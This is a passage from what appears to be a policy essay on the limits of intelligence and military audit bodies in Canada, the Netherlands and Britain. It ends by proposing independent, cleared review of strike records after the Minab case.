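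Auditors' access still has limits. An exception for Cabinet papers could prevent them from learning why ministers approved a system. They also cannot easily follow data from one country to another. If a Dutch detection contributed to an American strike, each country's auditors might see only their own country's part. Clearance also doesn't help when an agency never made the records, as the Dutch committee's criticism of access logging shows.

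Audit bodies usually cannot compel change. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, for example, makes recommendations and tracks whether agencies carry them out. The public also has to trust auditors whose evidence it cannot check and who may grow close to the people they inspect. Publishing each audit's method and sample size, and the agency's reply to each finding, would reduce that problem.

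The main gap is in jurisdiction. The Canadian and Dutch bodies examine intelligence work, and their remits, like the British commissioner's, were not designed for auditing air strikes. In the Minab case, the military investigated itself and then controlled the release of the findings. Congress could give a cleared body outside the Pentagon access to strike records and require it to publish an unclassified summary by a fixed date, even if the command involved has not finished its own review.
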